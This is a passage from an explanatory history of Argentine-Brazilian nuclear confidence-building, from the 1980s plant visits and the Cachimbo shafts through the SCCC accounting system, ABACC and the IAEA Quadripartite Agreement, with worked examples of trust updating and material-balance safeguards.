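The declaration also called for more visits and more exchange of information, so that each country would know the other's programme better, and it turned the working group into a permanent committee. It mentioned that technical visits to both enrichment plants had complemented the presidential ones. The technical visits are better evidence than the ceremonial ones because engineers can understand what they see.

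The declaration also lists the fields in which cooperation had advanced, starting with "safeguards techniques". Carasales was therefore slightly wrong to say that no joint document used the word "safeguards" before 1989. The two governments had not agreed to apply safeguards to each other, but their specialists were already working together on the methods. In the same declaration, the presidents insisted on their right to develop peaceful programmes "without restrictions".

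### Sarney at Ezeiza, November 1988

On the last visit, Sarney went to Argentina's pilot reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires. Argentina had started building it in 1979, and Brazilian technicians had seen long before how small it was, so Brazil probably learned little from the presidential visit that its experts did not already know. Ornstein remembered the atmosphere on all these visits as absolutely cordial. He said that "both sides showed everything they had", which does not quite fit his remark about manufacturing details.

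According to Spektor, the Ezeiza declaration reaffirmed the earlier ones. It also announced a joint project on fast breeder reactors, which turn uranium-238 into plutonium and can produce more fuel than they use. Recovering that plutonium requires reprocessing the fuel, so the project would have given a plant like Ezeiza a civilian purpose.

The idea came from a senior Argentine specialist who had been to India. He proposed that the two countries spend ten years on design and basic engineering and then pay jointly for a prototype. Brazil accepted, although only a couple of its people had followed the subject. Then budgets ran short and the commissions restricted travel. Neither government was prepared to commit to something so large, and Ornstein called the project "a beautiful illusion".

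### What an engineer could learn from a visit

The hosts kept secret how they made their machines, but visitors could still learn a good deal. In a gaseous diffusion plant like Pilcaniyeu, the number of steps limits how far uranium can be enriched in one run. Natural uranium needs more than 400 steps in a row to reach 4 per cent, more than 800 to reach 20 per cent and more than 1,600 to reach 90 per cent. An engineer who counted the compressors could therefore roughly check Argentina's promise to stop at 20 per cent. Feeding the product through again would get round the limit, but it takes time.

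Visitors learn less from seeing centrifuges than from seeing a diffusion plant. A centrifuge separates isotopes far better than a membrane does, so a short chain is enough for high enrichment, and the operator can connect the same machines in different ways. Counting them mainly shows how fast the plant can work. If each delivers five separative work units a year, a hundred machines need ten years to do the work for one bomb, and a thousand need one year. A visitor can count the machines without learning the rotor alloy.

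Saracho's aims of 1985, to reassure the neighbour and to keep industrial secrets, were therefore easier to combine than they looked, because hosts could show the scale of a facility while hiding its manufacturing methods. The guests may still have learned less than Ornstein's description of "unlimited" access suggests. He told the conference that Argentina had considered itself somewhat ahead of Brazil, and that he was hearing only then, in 2012, that the opposite was true. He may have said this out of politeness, but if he meant it, a senior Argentine official was still mistaken about which programme was ahead after years of visits.

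All of this applies only to the plant the visitors enter, and only on the day they are there. Staff can also disguise a plant, as those at Pilcaniyeu had done a few years earlier when they camouflaged everything for the American nuclear attaché.

### How much a rival should believe

Alfonsín's invitation resembled a strategy that the American psychologist Charles Osgood called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT, and set out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* in 1962. A government announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out whether or not its rival has promised anything, and invites the rival to respond in kind. The rival must be able to verify the step, and the government must remain safe if the rival does not respond. The government can take a larger step next if the rival reciprocates, but if the rival takes advantage, it resists and then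 tries again.

The sequence of visits from Pilcaniyeu to Aramar to Ezeiza follows Osgood's model fairly well, with two differences. Argentina did not announce a series of steps in advance, and it never had to decide whether to continue without a reply, because Brazil sent Ricupero's letter within two months and opened Aramar within nine.

Osgood explained how to begin, but not how much a suspicious rival should conclude from a friendly gesture. Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, addressed this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Neither state knows which kind it faces. Both kinds will make a gesture that carries little risk, so such a gesture doesn't help a rival tell them apart. A very risky gesture may deter even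 a trustworthy state, which could suffer badly if its partner turned out to be hostile. A gesture is convincing if it is risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state but not a trustworthy one.

Any host that opens a nuclear plant to visitors gives up some industrial secrets and bargaining power. A host with a hidden weapons programme also risks visitors noticing something. This extra risk makes the visit informative, but it almost disappears if the host can choose a plant with no evidence of weapons work and keep everyone away from the rest.

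Suppose Brazil thinks there is a 0.70 chance that Argentina's programme is peaceful. It also thinks a peaceful Argentina would open its plant with a probability of 0.8, since even an honest host might want to protect its technology, and a deceptive one with a probability of 0.3. Out of 100 such cases, Argentina would be peaceful in 70 and would open the plant in 56 of those. It would be deceptive in the other 30 and would open the plant in 9. If Argentina opens the plant, the chance that its programme is peaceful therefore rises from 0.70 to 56 out of 65, or about 0.86.

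Now suppose that a deceiver can show one clean plant and hide another, and so invites visitors with probability 0.7. Then 21 of the 30 deceivers also invite visitors, and the chance that a host is honest falls to 56 in 77, or about 0.73. Flying a hundred people to Patagonia would then have raised Brazil's estimate by only about three points, from 0.70.

| Chance that a deceiver would open the plant | Belief in peaceful intent after a visit | Belief after a refusal |
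| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (hiding is risky) | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 (it can hide a second plant) | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 (the visitor chooses the site) | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The numbers are invented, and the last row rests on the generous assumption that a peaceful host would be just as willing to let visitors choose. But the pattern depends on the gap between the two kinds of host, not on the exact figures, and that gap widens when visitors are free to choose.

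The right-hand column bears on the argument between Saracho and Wheeler. In the first row, a visit raises belief by 16 points, but a refusal lowers it by 30. After Sarney accepted Alfonsín's invitation, he could not have kept Aramar closed without a similar drop in belief. Alfonsín's gesture therefore put pressure on Brazil even though he attached no condition to it.

A second tour of Pilcaniyeu would add less evidence than an independent test, because a host that has successfully hidden another plant during one tour can keep hiding it during later ones. An independent test with the odds in the first row would raise belief from 0.86 to 0.94. Visits to different places, with different technicians, help more than repeat tours.

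### The shafts at Cachimbo

No visit covered the air force's site in the Serra do Cachimbo, in the south of the Amazonian state of Pará. On 8 August 1986 *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had dug two shafts there for nuclear tests, though Castro Neves remembered three. The site was about 1,700 kilometres from Aramar, which belonged to the navy, so Alfonsín could have spent a week with the centrifuges at Aramar without learning anything about the shafts.

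In an unsigned note, Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste and that it had kept them secret because environmental groups would have objected. Ornstein's colleagues doubted this because the place did not look suitable for permanent storage, and they accepted that somebody might have meant it for a future test. Castro Neves, who had been there in 1984 and 1985, said that it suited neither purpose because drilling there struck water. He saw no equipment for a test, and thought that starting a weapons programme with a testing ground was doing things in the wrong order.

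However, Figueiredo's air force minister, General Délio Jardim de Mattos, sent the president a paper proposing a "peaceful" nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the day before civilians were due to take office. The paper admitted that Brazil had not made any suitable material and suggested using uranium enriched to 93 per cent that the country had bought from China for research reactors. Castro Neves, who had to write an assessment for Figueiredo, called the plan madness and doubted that the small container held enough for a bomb. Figueiredo told his staff to forget it. The proposal shows another gap in a system of visits to enrichment plants, since the material would not have come from any of them.

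Argentina asked the Brazilian embassy for information, received the note, and took the matter no further. Saracho said this was because relations were very good at the time and "we did not ask for more than that". Argentina had better reasons not to press. Its specialists knew enough about Brazil's programme to believe that it had nothing to test, and a shaft without bomb material is not an urgent danger. According to Spektor, Argentina had known about the site before the newspaper did, so its officials were surprised mainly by the leak. They also understood that Brazil's services ran separate programmes and that Sarney could not simply give them orders. Spektor describes the resulting policy as "strategic patience", in which Argentina would keep pushing for openness and accept that Brazil would follow slowly.

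Argentina was also in a weak position to demand an inspection. Pilcaniyeu was still closed to Brazilians in August 1986. In September *Folha* reported similar holes in Argentina, and the head of the Argentine atomic energy commission had to deny that they were for tests. A public quarrel would have given Brazil a reason to ask for access as well.

It is uncertain how calm the Argentines were. At a workshop in Israel in 1996, officials and experts from both countries did not dispute the claim that the shafts had seriously worried governments and scientists. The witnesses in Rio remembered only some bewilderment. Mallea and colleagues accept their version, although they also warn that these witnesses tended to play down tensions. The invitation to Pilcaniyeu suggests a level of concern somewhere between the two accounts. If the Wilson Center is right that the invitation was a response to Cachimbo,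 Argentina was worried enough to act, but it did so by opening one of its own plants to the Brazilians rather than by demanding to see the shafts.

Kydd's model treats a state as a single actor that knows its own intentions, and Cachimbo also shows how poorly that assumption fits here. Castro Neves said that each Brazilian service welcomed safeguards on the others' programmes but wanted none on its own. When the navy opened Aramar, it revealed something about itself and about Sarney, but very little about the air force. In 2005 Sarney told an interviewer that he had ordered the military to close Cachimbo and that it had not obeyed. Castro Neves suspected him of embellishing his role, since Sarney had received a report about the shaft when he took office. Ornstein and his colleagues were unhappy with the interview, which revived doubts they had put aside years before.

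Brazil's government kept denying the test site until 1990. On 18 September that year, President Collor sealed one of the shafts at Cachimbo in a ceremony in front of the press. His environment secretary, José Lutzenberger, urinated into it on camera. Castro Neves said that another shaft was also shut, but television viewers in Buenos Aires had seen Collor close only the one he chose to show.

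## The common accounting system of 1990

Alfonsín left office in July 1989 and Sarney in March 1990. Both men had identified themselves so closely with the nuclear talks that many observers, according to Carasales, asked whether the talks would outlast their presidencies. The worry was reasonable, because none of the declarations they had signed obliged a successor to let anyone into a plant.

Both countries' new presidents continued the nuclear cooperation. Carlos Menem visited Brazil in August 1989, a month after taking office, and told Sarney that he firmly supported it. Fernando Collor, the first president Brazilians had elected directly in more than twenty years, expressed the same support in Buenos Aires in July 1990. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* recounts that he ended the armed forces' secret programme and kept only the submarine project, under civilian oversight and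 safeguards. Ten weeks after sealing the shaft at Cachimbo, he met Menem at Foz do Iguaçu to sign a new nuclear declaration.

By 1990 officials in both countries had also concluded that goodwill between them would not reassure anyone else. Carasales describes foreign observers who thought the cooperation was meant to distract from weapons work, and others feared that Argentina and Brazil might build a bomb together. Visits did little to ease these suspicions. Brazilian engineers had been inside Pilcaniyeu, but a sceptic in Washington had only their word for what they saw, and had less reason to trust it as the two countries grew friendlier. Accounts of nuclear material are more useful to outsiders because a government can hand them over for outsiders to check.

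### Five months of drafting

In July 1990 the two governments asked their safeguards specialists to write a common set of rules. Marco Marzo, one of the Brazilian specialists, recalled the request as "very mysterious" in *Afternoon Session*, a talk at the 1996 workshop in Israel. The specialists met five or six times, alternating between the countries, and found it difficult to merge the two sets of national regulations. The common rules were meant to give anyone who used nuclear material the same duties and rights in both countries.

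Marzo said that between July and November nobody mentioned international safeguards or a joint agency to the specialists, who expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country. This is hard to reconcile with Carasales's account that policy-makers recognized by 1990 that they needed international verification. Either the policy-makers decided late in the year or they did not tell the people doing the drafting.

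The confusion created extra work because the specialists had modelled their rules on the IAEA's older agreements, which cover particular plants or supplies. When they learned that the IAEA would be involved after all, they had to rewrite everything to fit its full-scope model, and plant operators had to change how they kept records. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* gives the drafting time as a year, which probably includes the rewriting.

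### The declaration of 28 November 1990

Menem and Collor made three main decisions at Foz do Iguaçu. Stephen Burns, an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, circulated an English translation of their declaration to his colleagues a few days later (Burns (1990), in *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*).

First, the presidents approved the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC) and applied it to all nuclear activities in both countries. They gave their officials 45 days, until 12 January 1991, to complete four tasks:

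- exchange lists describing all their nuclear plants
- exchange declarations of their initial stocks of nuclear material
- carry out the first reciprocal inspections of each other's central records
- present the system of records and reports to the IAEA.

The inspections on this list were modest, since the inspectors would read ledgers in an office. But the presidents also noted that the permanent committee's control system provided for reciprocal inspections of every nuclear plant. That committee had grown out of the working group that Brazil offered in 1985 as a way to avoid discussing visits.

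The second decision was to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the SCCC. Both governments could then accept full-scope safeguards under rules they had partly written, without joining the NPT.

Third, they would take steps to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for both countries, including changes to its text. In Burns's English version, the two governments would do this "pending the conclusion" of the IAEA agreement, or before it was concluded. But in the Spanish text that both governments sent to the United Nations, they would do it once that agreement was concluded. The Spanish version matches the order of events. The two countries signed the agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, and the treaty's parties approved the changes the following August.

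Some accounts credit the declaration with more than it contains. Carasales writes that it created the joint agency, ABACC, but the declaration does not mention an agency, and the presidents established ABACC by treaty in 1991. New Scientist's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* (1991) reported an agreement not to produce nuclear weapons, but the presidents had only repeated existing commitments to peaceful use, which still did not rule out "peaceful" nuclear explosions.

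The next day, White House press secretary Marlin Fitzwater (1990) applauded the announcement and said he expected it to lead to early full-scope IAEA safeguards. This supports Carasales's view of what outsiders wanted, since Washington treated the mutual inspections as a route to international ones.

### When the inspections began

Sources date the first mutual inspections from 1990 to 1992, mainly because they refer to different inspections. According to Marzo, the two countries ran an improvised inspection regime between December 1990 and December 1991, and exchanged their lists and inventories in January 1991. The first inspections of central records were due by 12 January, so they probably took place in December 1990 or January 1991. The timeline in ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* puts the first inspections in 1991–1992, alongside the opening of the agency's headquarters, because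 it covers only the agency's own inspections.

| Step | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Presidents approve the SCCC | 28 November 1990 |
| Improvised mutual inspections begin | December 1990 or January 1991 |
| Governments exchange lists of plants and stocks | January 1991 |
| The treaty containing the SCCC enters into force | 12 December 1991 |
| ABACC's secretariat starts work | July 1992 |
| ABACC receives declarations of initial stocks | September 1992 |
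| ABACC finishes checking material that the IAEA had not safeguarded | December 1993 |

The rules existed on paper from November 1990, became binding a year later and came into regular use only from the second half of 1992. Marzo, Biaggio and Raffo, three ABACC officials, write in *Coopération nucléaire en Amérique du Sud* (1994) that the agency began with the plants and material outside IAEA safeguards, including the enrichment programmes. They count 56 inspections by December 1993, while the figures Marzo presented in 1996 add up to 46. On either count, the agency was still small when it inspected the sites that had caused the most suspicion.

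### Sites, questionnaires and reports

The SCCC covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, including military ones. Marzo stressed that "exclusively peaceful" did not exempt the armed forces, and inspectors have to enter a naval base to check Brazil's centrifuge plant. By 1996 the system covered 67 sites, 37 in Argentina and 30 in Brazil. Twenty-eight of them were minor locations, such as laboratories, which hold no more than one "effective kilogram". This unit weights material by its usefulness for a bomb, so ten tonnes of natural uranium make one effective kilogram, as do 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

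Each operator first fills in a technical questionnaire about the plant. According to Marzo (2004), in *Regional Arrangements*, it must describe the plant's purpose, layout and nominal capacity, the path that nuclear material takes through the plant, how the operator measures the material, and any features that would help inspectors to seal or watch it. Inspectors may then visit to verify the answers. The national authority can keep sensitive details at a place of its choosing and let the agency read them there, which helps to protect industrial secrets because the inspectors do not take a copy away.

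The agency uses the questionnaire to design its checks. The result is an application manual for each plant that sets out how to control and verify its material (Oliveira and Do Canto, 2014, *ABACC, un ejemplo de integración y transparencia*).

For accounting purposes, a plant consists of one or more material balance areas. Each area needs boundaries clear enough for the operator to measure everything that enters or leaves. Walls make this easier, so the IAEA's model agreement recommends using physical containment to define the boundaries. A fuel factory might have one area for its store and another for its production line, so that a loss in either is not hidden in the plant's total.

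Operators record every change in stock and report it to their own national authority, which passes the reports on to ABACC. The reports must reach ABACC within 20 days of the end of the month. The authority must also give at least 20 days' notice of transfers above one effective kilogram, so inspectors have time to check the material before it moves. In 2003 ABACC processed 464 reports.

From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, listing, weighing and sampling everything present, and must report the results within 20 days. Inspectors audit the books against the plant's own records, count items and take measurements, and they return between inventories for shorter checks. They send samples taken in either country to a laboratory in the other, so neither country analyses the evidence about itself. Marzo complained that transporting nuclear samples across South America was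 difficult and expensive.

### A worked balance

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books should then show 1,050 kg. The operator takes an inventory and finds 1,047 kg.

1,000 + 200 − 150 − 1,047 = 3 kg

These 3 kg are the material unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen them, but uranium also sticks to the inside of pipes and goes out with waste, and every scale and sample has some error. The inspector therefore has to compare the difference with the measurement uncertainty. American regulations, as published on the legal website FindLaw, require the same comparison, with a plant calculating both its inventory difference and the standard error.

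If the standard error here is 2 kg, the shortage is one and a half times as large as the typical error. An honest plant would show a shortage of 3 kg or more about once in 15 inventories, so this is no reason for an alarm. (If "2 kg" instead means a range that covers 95 per cent of errors, the standard error is only about 1 kg, and the same shortage would call for an investigation.)

The inspector must also decide how large a shortage should trigger an alarm. With a threshold of three standard errors, or 6 kg, an honest operator would almost never face an accusation, but someone who took 5 kg would escape detection about two times in three.

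Whether 5 kg matters depends on the enrichment. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for processing losses. The significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, and 8 kg of plutonium.

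| Enrichment of the missing 3 kg | Uranium-235 missing | Significant quantity | Share of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 per cent | 0.12 kg | 75 kg | 0.2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.6 kg | 25 kg | 2.4 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 kg | 25 kg | 11 per cent |

At 4 per cent, even the whole plant holds only about 42 kg of uranium-235, well short of one significant quantity. At 90 per cent, a shortage of 3 kg would still be far too little for a bomb, but ten such shortages in a row would be enough, so inspectors add up the differences over time. Independent random errors partly cancel, so after ten inventories the standard error of the total would be only about 6 kg, against a shortage of 30 kg. A scale that overweighs every delivery could produce the same pattern, so the inspector would check the scale before accusing anyone.

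This method works best in small plants. With the example's error of about 0.2 per cent, the accounts of a reprocessing plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could be off by 16 kg, or two significant quantities. Argentina and Brazil had no plants on that scale. Marzo told the workshop that they had more research facilities than commercial ones.

### Seals, cameras and the number of inspections

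After inspectors check a container, they close it with a metal seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they can rely on the old measurement instead of measuring again. Someone could replace a seal with a fake, so ABACC marks each one with a unique pattern and photographs it before use. When an inspector removes a seal, staff at headquarters cut it open and compare the pattern with the photograph. ABACC applied about 2,000 of these seals in its first four years.

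Cameras are used to detect material being moved between inspections. In 1996 Marzo called surveillance a weak point, because the agency lacked money and experience. It was installing its first system at Brazil's enrichment plant, with equipment for which the US Department of Energy had paid $400,000. From 1998 it used its own equipment at an enrichment plant and two nuclear power stations.

How often inspectors visit depends on the type and amount of material, how much the plant handles in a year, and the "conversion time", which is the time needed to turn the material into bomb parts. This is about a week for highly enriched uranium metal and can be up to a year for low-enriched uranium. Marzo added that the criteria also include the plant's strategic importance, its links to other plants and the quality of the operator's measurements. He preferred this to the IAEA's practice, which he considered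 arbitrary because its broad guidelines let it inspect as often as it liked. He worked for the rival agency, but governments that had resisted outside inspectors for twenty years would have had good reason to want the number of inspections fixed in advance.

The IAEA's model agreement recommends concentrating on material that is easy to make into weapons and keeping other checks to a minimum. ABACC could not follow this fully at first. Marzo and colleagues found that research laboratories changed their processes often and used many kinds of material, so the first inspections took far more work than the laboratories' small stocks seemed to justify. Inspectors spent 683 person-days at the sites in 1995, compared with 400 in 2003.

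### Diversion and undeclared plants

Accounting is good at catching diversion from declared stocks. An operator who removes uranium has to leave a shortage or falsify the books. To escape detection, false entries have to match the operating records, the inspectors' measurements and the accounts of whoever sent or received the material. If a sender reports shipping 150 kg and the receiving plant records 140 kg, the sender will have to explain the difference.

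But if a government feeds an undeclared plant with undeclared uranium, every balance in the country can still come out at zero. Both countries had uranium in the ground. Marzo said that the SCCC used the IAEA's starting point for safeguards, so full accounting began only when uranium was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Diverting uranium before that point would leave no gap in the balances.

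The accounts also do not cover equipment. Marzo thought both countries would refuse to let the IAEA into a centrifuge factory, because no nuclear material enters one. So inspectors could check the machines in a declared enrichment hall without knowing how many more the factory had made.

The opening declaration is a particular weak spot, because a government that leaves out a stock at the start can keep perfect books afterwards. Marzo recalled that South Africa announced it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons while the IAEA was still checking whether the country's initial inventory was complete. As a result, the IAEA took extra care with Argentina and Brazil. It finished measuring their declared stocks in March 1995, but a year later it was still comparing the declarations with what the plants could have produced. The same problem arises in other countries. In the early 2020s, according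 to Hiroshima for Peace, 45 countries had full-scope safeguards but not the IAEA's stronger inspection protocol, and the agency concluded only that their declared material remained in peaceful use.

Marzo's answer was that the nuclear community in each country was so small that everyone knew the people able to run an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Nearly all of them worked with ABACC as advisers or inspectors, so he thought a secret project would be very hard to hide. Pilcaniyeu is evidence against this, since Argentina had kept it secret even from senior nuclear officials such as Ornstein.

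Marzo's evidence about access is more persuasive. Argentina had stopped building a large reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires. Because the plant held no nuclear material, the government did not have to report on it. ABACC asked to see the site anyway, and its inspectors found that workers had dismantled parts of it. Marzo was confident he could get similar access if a newspaper reported suspicious activity, but he admitted that he could not name any provision giving him the right to it. He also did not know what would happen if relations between the two countries went bad.

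## The Guadalajara Agreement, the joint agency and the IAEA

Until mid-1991, the accounting rules and mutual inspections were based only on a presidential declaration, so a later president could have dropped them without breaking a treaty. According to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), the two foreign ministers signed a binding agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. They were there for a summit of Latin American countries with Spain and Portugal. Both congresses approved the treaty within five months, and it entered into force on 12 December 1991.

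### What the treaty requires

FUNAG (1991), the publishing foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry, printed the Portuguese text of the Guadalajara Agreement with the government's press note. In Article I, Argentina and Brazil promise to use all nuclear material and plants under their control only for peaceful purposes. They also promise not to test, make, acquire or store nuclear weapons, and to stop anyone else from doing so on their territory.

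The same article bans every other nuclear explosive device, closing the gap left by the 1985 declaration, on the grounds that nobody can at present technically distinguish a peaceful device from a weapon. The ban lasts only as long as that remains true. In theory, a device that could dig canals but not serve as a weapon could end it, but such a device is hard to imagine because both uses need the same explosion. The condition probably mattered more as a way for both governments to give up peaceful nuclear explosions without admitting that they had been wrong to defend them for twenty years. Collor had already renounced such explosions in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

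Article II protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy and each country's industrial secrets. Article III permits nuclear propulsion, including in submarines, and classes it as a peaceful use, as Brazil's navy had wanted from the start. Articles IV and V put all nuclear material in both countries under the SCCC and give the system the force of a treaty. The treaty's annex contains only the system's basic guidelines, so the new joint agency, ABACC, can agree on detailed procedures and plant manuals with the two governments without amending the treaty. This was useful because specialists were still rewriting the procedures and manuals.

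The treaty covers cheating in less detail. If inspectors find a discrepancy, ABACC notifies the country concerned, which must correct it. ABACC must also tell both governments if one of them breaks the agreement. Diplomats settle disagreements about what the treaty means, without a court or arbitrator. If one country seriously breaches the treaty, the other may suspend or end all or part of it, and must notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

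Ending the treaty is a weak remedy. If Argentina caught Brazil diverting uranium and ended the treaty, it would lose its right to inspect Brazilian plants just when it most needed to, though it would regain its own freedom to act and could publicly accuse Brazil. Either country can also leave on six months' notice without giving a reason.

### Who inspects whom

ABACC has a governing commission, a permanent secretariat and a list of part-time inspectors. Each country appoints two of the commission's four members. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the secretariat has twelve professionals, six from each country, and eleven support staff. The post of secretary alternates every year between an Argentine and a Brazilian. The headquarters are in Rio de Janeiro, so the treaty gave Argentina the first turn.

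Each government proposes inspectors, the commission approves the list, and the secretariat chooses from it for each mission. The inspectors spend most of their time working in their own country's nuclear sector. In 2024 the list had 100 names, and the secretariat called on 55 of them.

Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, so an inspector has no employer or compatriots to protect at the plant, and knows from daily work how such a plant should run. But an inspector from a competing nuclear industry is also well placed to recognize a valuable trade secret. The treaty forbids inspectors to reveal what they learn, even after they leave ABACC, but each country punishes only its own nationals, so a Brazilian who took home an Argentine design would face a Brazilian court under Brazilian law.

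Carasales writes that for Argentina to accept inspections by Brazil, or the reverse, "was too much", but both could accept a body that belonged to the two of them. Under either arrangement a Brazilian would inspect Pilcaniyeu, but an inspector on a mission for the joint agency answers only to its secretariat, where half the professionals are Argentine. The secretariat plans the inspection and evaluates the results, and the commission supervises its work. Neither government can send its own people into the other's plants to look for whatever interests it.

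Carasales still overstates the point. For a year before the treaty took effect, the two countries inspected each other under an improvised system without a joint agency, and the specialists who wrote the rules had expected this to continue. The two governments could evidently tolerate direct inspection for a while. His claim is more plausible for a permanent arrangement, which has to survive quarrels and changes of government.

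One weakness of a joint agency is that nobody can break a tie. The treaty lets the commission write its own rules of procedure. If those rules require a majority, the two members from an accused country can block a finding against it.

### Adding the IAEA

Carasales thought ABACC could be enough to reassure Argentina and Brazil about each other, but not to reassure the foreign observers who feared a joint bomb. Cross-inspection does not protect against collusion, because both governments would want the same false result.

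The talks with the IAEA were difficult. They involved four parties, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA, and the two governments had opposed full-scope safeguards for decades. Carasales describes an unspoken understanding that the obligations would be virtually identical to those of the NPT, which both governments still rejected. Their own accounting system became the basis of the agreement, although negotiators also studied the IAEA's arrangement with Euratom, according to the Brazilian press note published by FUNAG. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, called the planned agreement "sui generis", or one of a kind.

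Menem and Collor watched the signing of the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna on 13 December 1991. ABACC signed as a full party, one day after the treaty that created it entered into force and seven months before its secretariat started work.

The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) sets out how the two agencies share the work:

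- ABACC collects accounting reports from the two countries, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA the changes every month.
- Both agencies examine the design information for each plant.
- They plan inspections together, and ABACC sends the IAEA its reports on all inspections under the agreement.
- When both need samples, they take them at the same time from the same randomly chosen items.
- The IAEA also makes its own measurements, so that it can verify ABACC's findings.

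The agreement requires the IAEA to verify independently and also to avoid "unnecessary duplication", two aims that can conflict when the agencies share samples. Suppose a store holds 100 drums and somebody has tampered with one. If both agencies test the same ten drums, they have a 10 per cent chance of including the bad one. If each chose its own ten at random, the chance would be 19 per cent. However, testing the same drums is cheaper and shows whether one agency's laboratory has made a mistake.

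The parties also agree in advance how much inspection each plant should normally need. Those estimates hold only while ABACC keeps up its own inspections and reports. If ABACC became careless, the IAEA could ask to revise them.

Both countries kept some control over what outsiders saw. They can object to individual IAEA inspectors through ABACC, although repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board. They can also ask the IAEA to study sensitive designs on their own premises or ABACC's.

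The penalties are stronger than in the bilateral treaty. The IAEA's board can act without proof of diversion if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a government cannot escape simply by hiding the evidence. The board must first give the country a reasonable chance to reassure it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, writes that the IAEA would refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agreement provides only that the board "may" make such reports.

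However, the agreement lasts only as long as both countries remain in the Guadalajara treaty. In 1991 either country could therefore have ended the IAEA's full-scope inspections as well, by giving the other six months' notice.

The Quadripartite Agreement entered into force on 4 March 1994, more than two years after the signing. Brazil caused most of the delay. Carasales describes an active lobby there against both this agreement and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, whose arguments were similar to those in Argentina but much more forceful. Collor, who had signed for Brazil, resigned in December 1992 during his impeachment trial. ABACC was inspecting throughout the delay, so the two countries had about two years of joint inspections before the IAEA's full-scope safeguards took effect.

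### Tlatelolco and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Argentina, Brazil and Chile proposed changes to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The changes focused on inspections and left the ban on nuclear weapons alone. The treaty had its own organization, OPANAL, which could order special inspections but had never carried one out. Carasales writes that the three governments thought OPANAL lacked the staff and equipment, and that the IAEA was far better qualified. According to the Brazilian press material, the original clauses could lead to "excessive and unnecessary" demands for inspections.

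After resisting the IAEA for so long, the two governments now wanted to give it more work. By 1992 they had negotiated their own terms with the IAEA, including protection for their designs, and they had no comparable arrangement with OPANAL.

The treaty's parties approved the changes in August 1992. Argentina and Chile ratified them on 18 January 1994, and Brazil followed on 30 May. (Carasales dates Chile's ratification to 1990, which must be a misprint, since the changes did not yet exist.) All three also waived a clause that would have kept the treaty from taking effect until every country in the region had joined, because Cuba had not yet done so.

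Argentina's Congress approved the NPT on 23 December 1994, after 25 years of official hostility to it. Only Alfonsín's Radical Party put up token resistance. The government completed its accession on 10 February 1995.

Brazil stayed out of the NPT longer than Argentina. In May 1994, a Brazilian foreign ministry official said the country was not considering joining. Both governments had already accepted obligations at least as demanding as the treaty's. Brazil concluded from this that joining was unnecessary, while Argentina concluded that it might as well join. Carasales predicted that Brazil would change its position in the long run, and it joined on 18 September 1998 under President Fernando Henrique Cardoso.

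When Argentina and Brazil joined the NPT, they accepted a ban on all nuclear explosive devices, without the Guadalajara treaty's condition about technical progress. The NPT also requires its non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards, so either country would still need a safeguards agreement with the IAEA if it left the bilateral system today.

### Inspections since 1992

ABACC carried out its 1,000th inspection in 2000, its 2,000th in 2009 and its 3,000th in 2018. It has kept a nearly steady pace of a little over 100 a year. NTI counted 99 inspections in 2010, 123 in 2012, 118 in 2013 and 107 in 2014. ABACC's latest figures, for 2025, show 119 inspections at 75 sites, with 98 inspectors on its list.

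The 2024 report has more detail:

| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites under safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| Enrichment sites among them | 2 | 3 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections among them | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check design information | 39 | 22 |
| Days of work by inspectors | 156 | 387 |

Brazil had half as many sites but took up more than twice as many days. One job accounts for much of this. From April to September, the Angra 2 power station moved used fuel into dry storage, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. (The report puts the increase in inspection work over 2023 at nearly 40 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another.)

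At the end of 2025 the two countries held 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is the IAEA's rough unit for the amount in one bomb. Most of the material is probably plutonium inside used reactor fuel, which they would have to reprocess before using it in bombs, so the total does not mean they were close to having thousands of them.

The system is cheap for what it covers. NTI reports that ABACC's first 1,200 or so inspections, through about 2002, cost around $20 million. That is less than $17,000 per inspection, including the agency's running costs. The figure excludes the IAEA's spending and probably the salaries inspectors draw from their regular employers.

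The secretariat found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments in 2024. Its inspectors measure and sample the declared material themselves, so this finding is good evidence that the countries are complying at declared plants, but much weaker evidence that neither has a secret plant.

### The Additional Protocol

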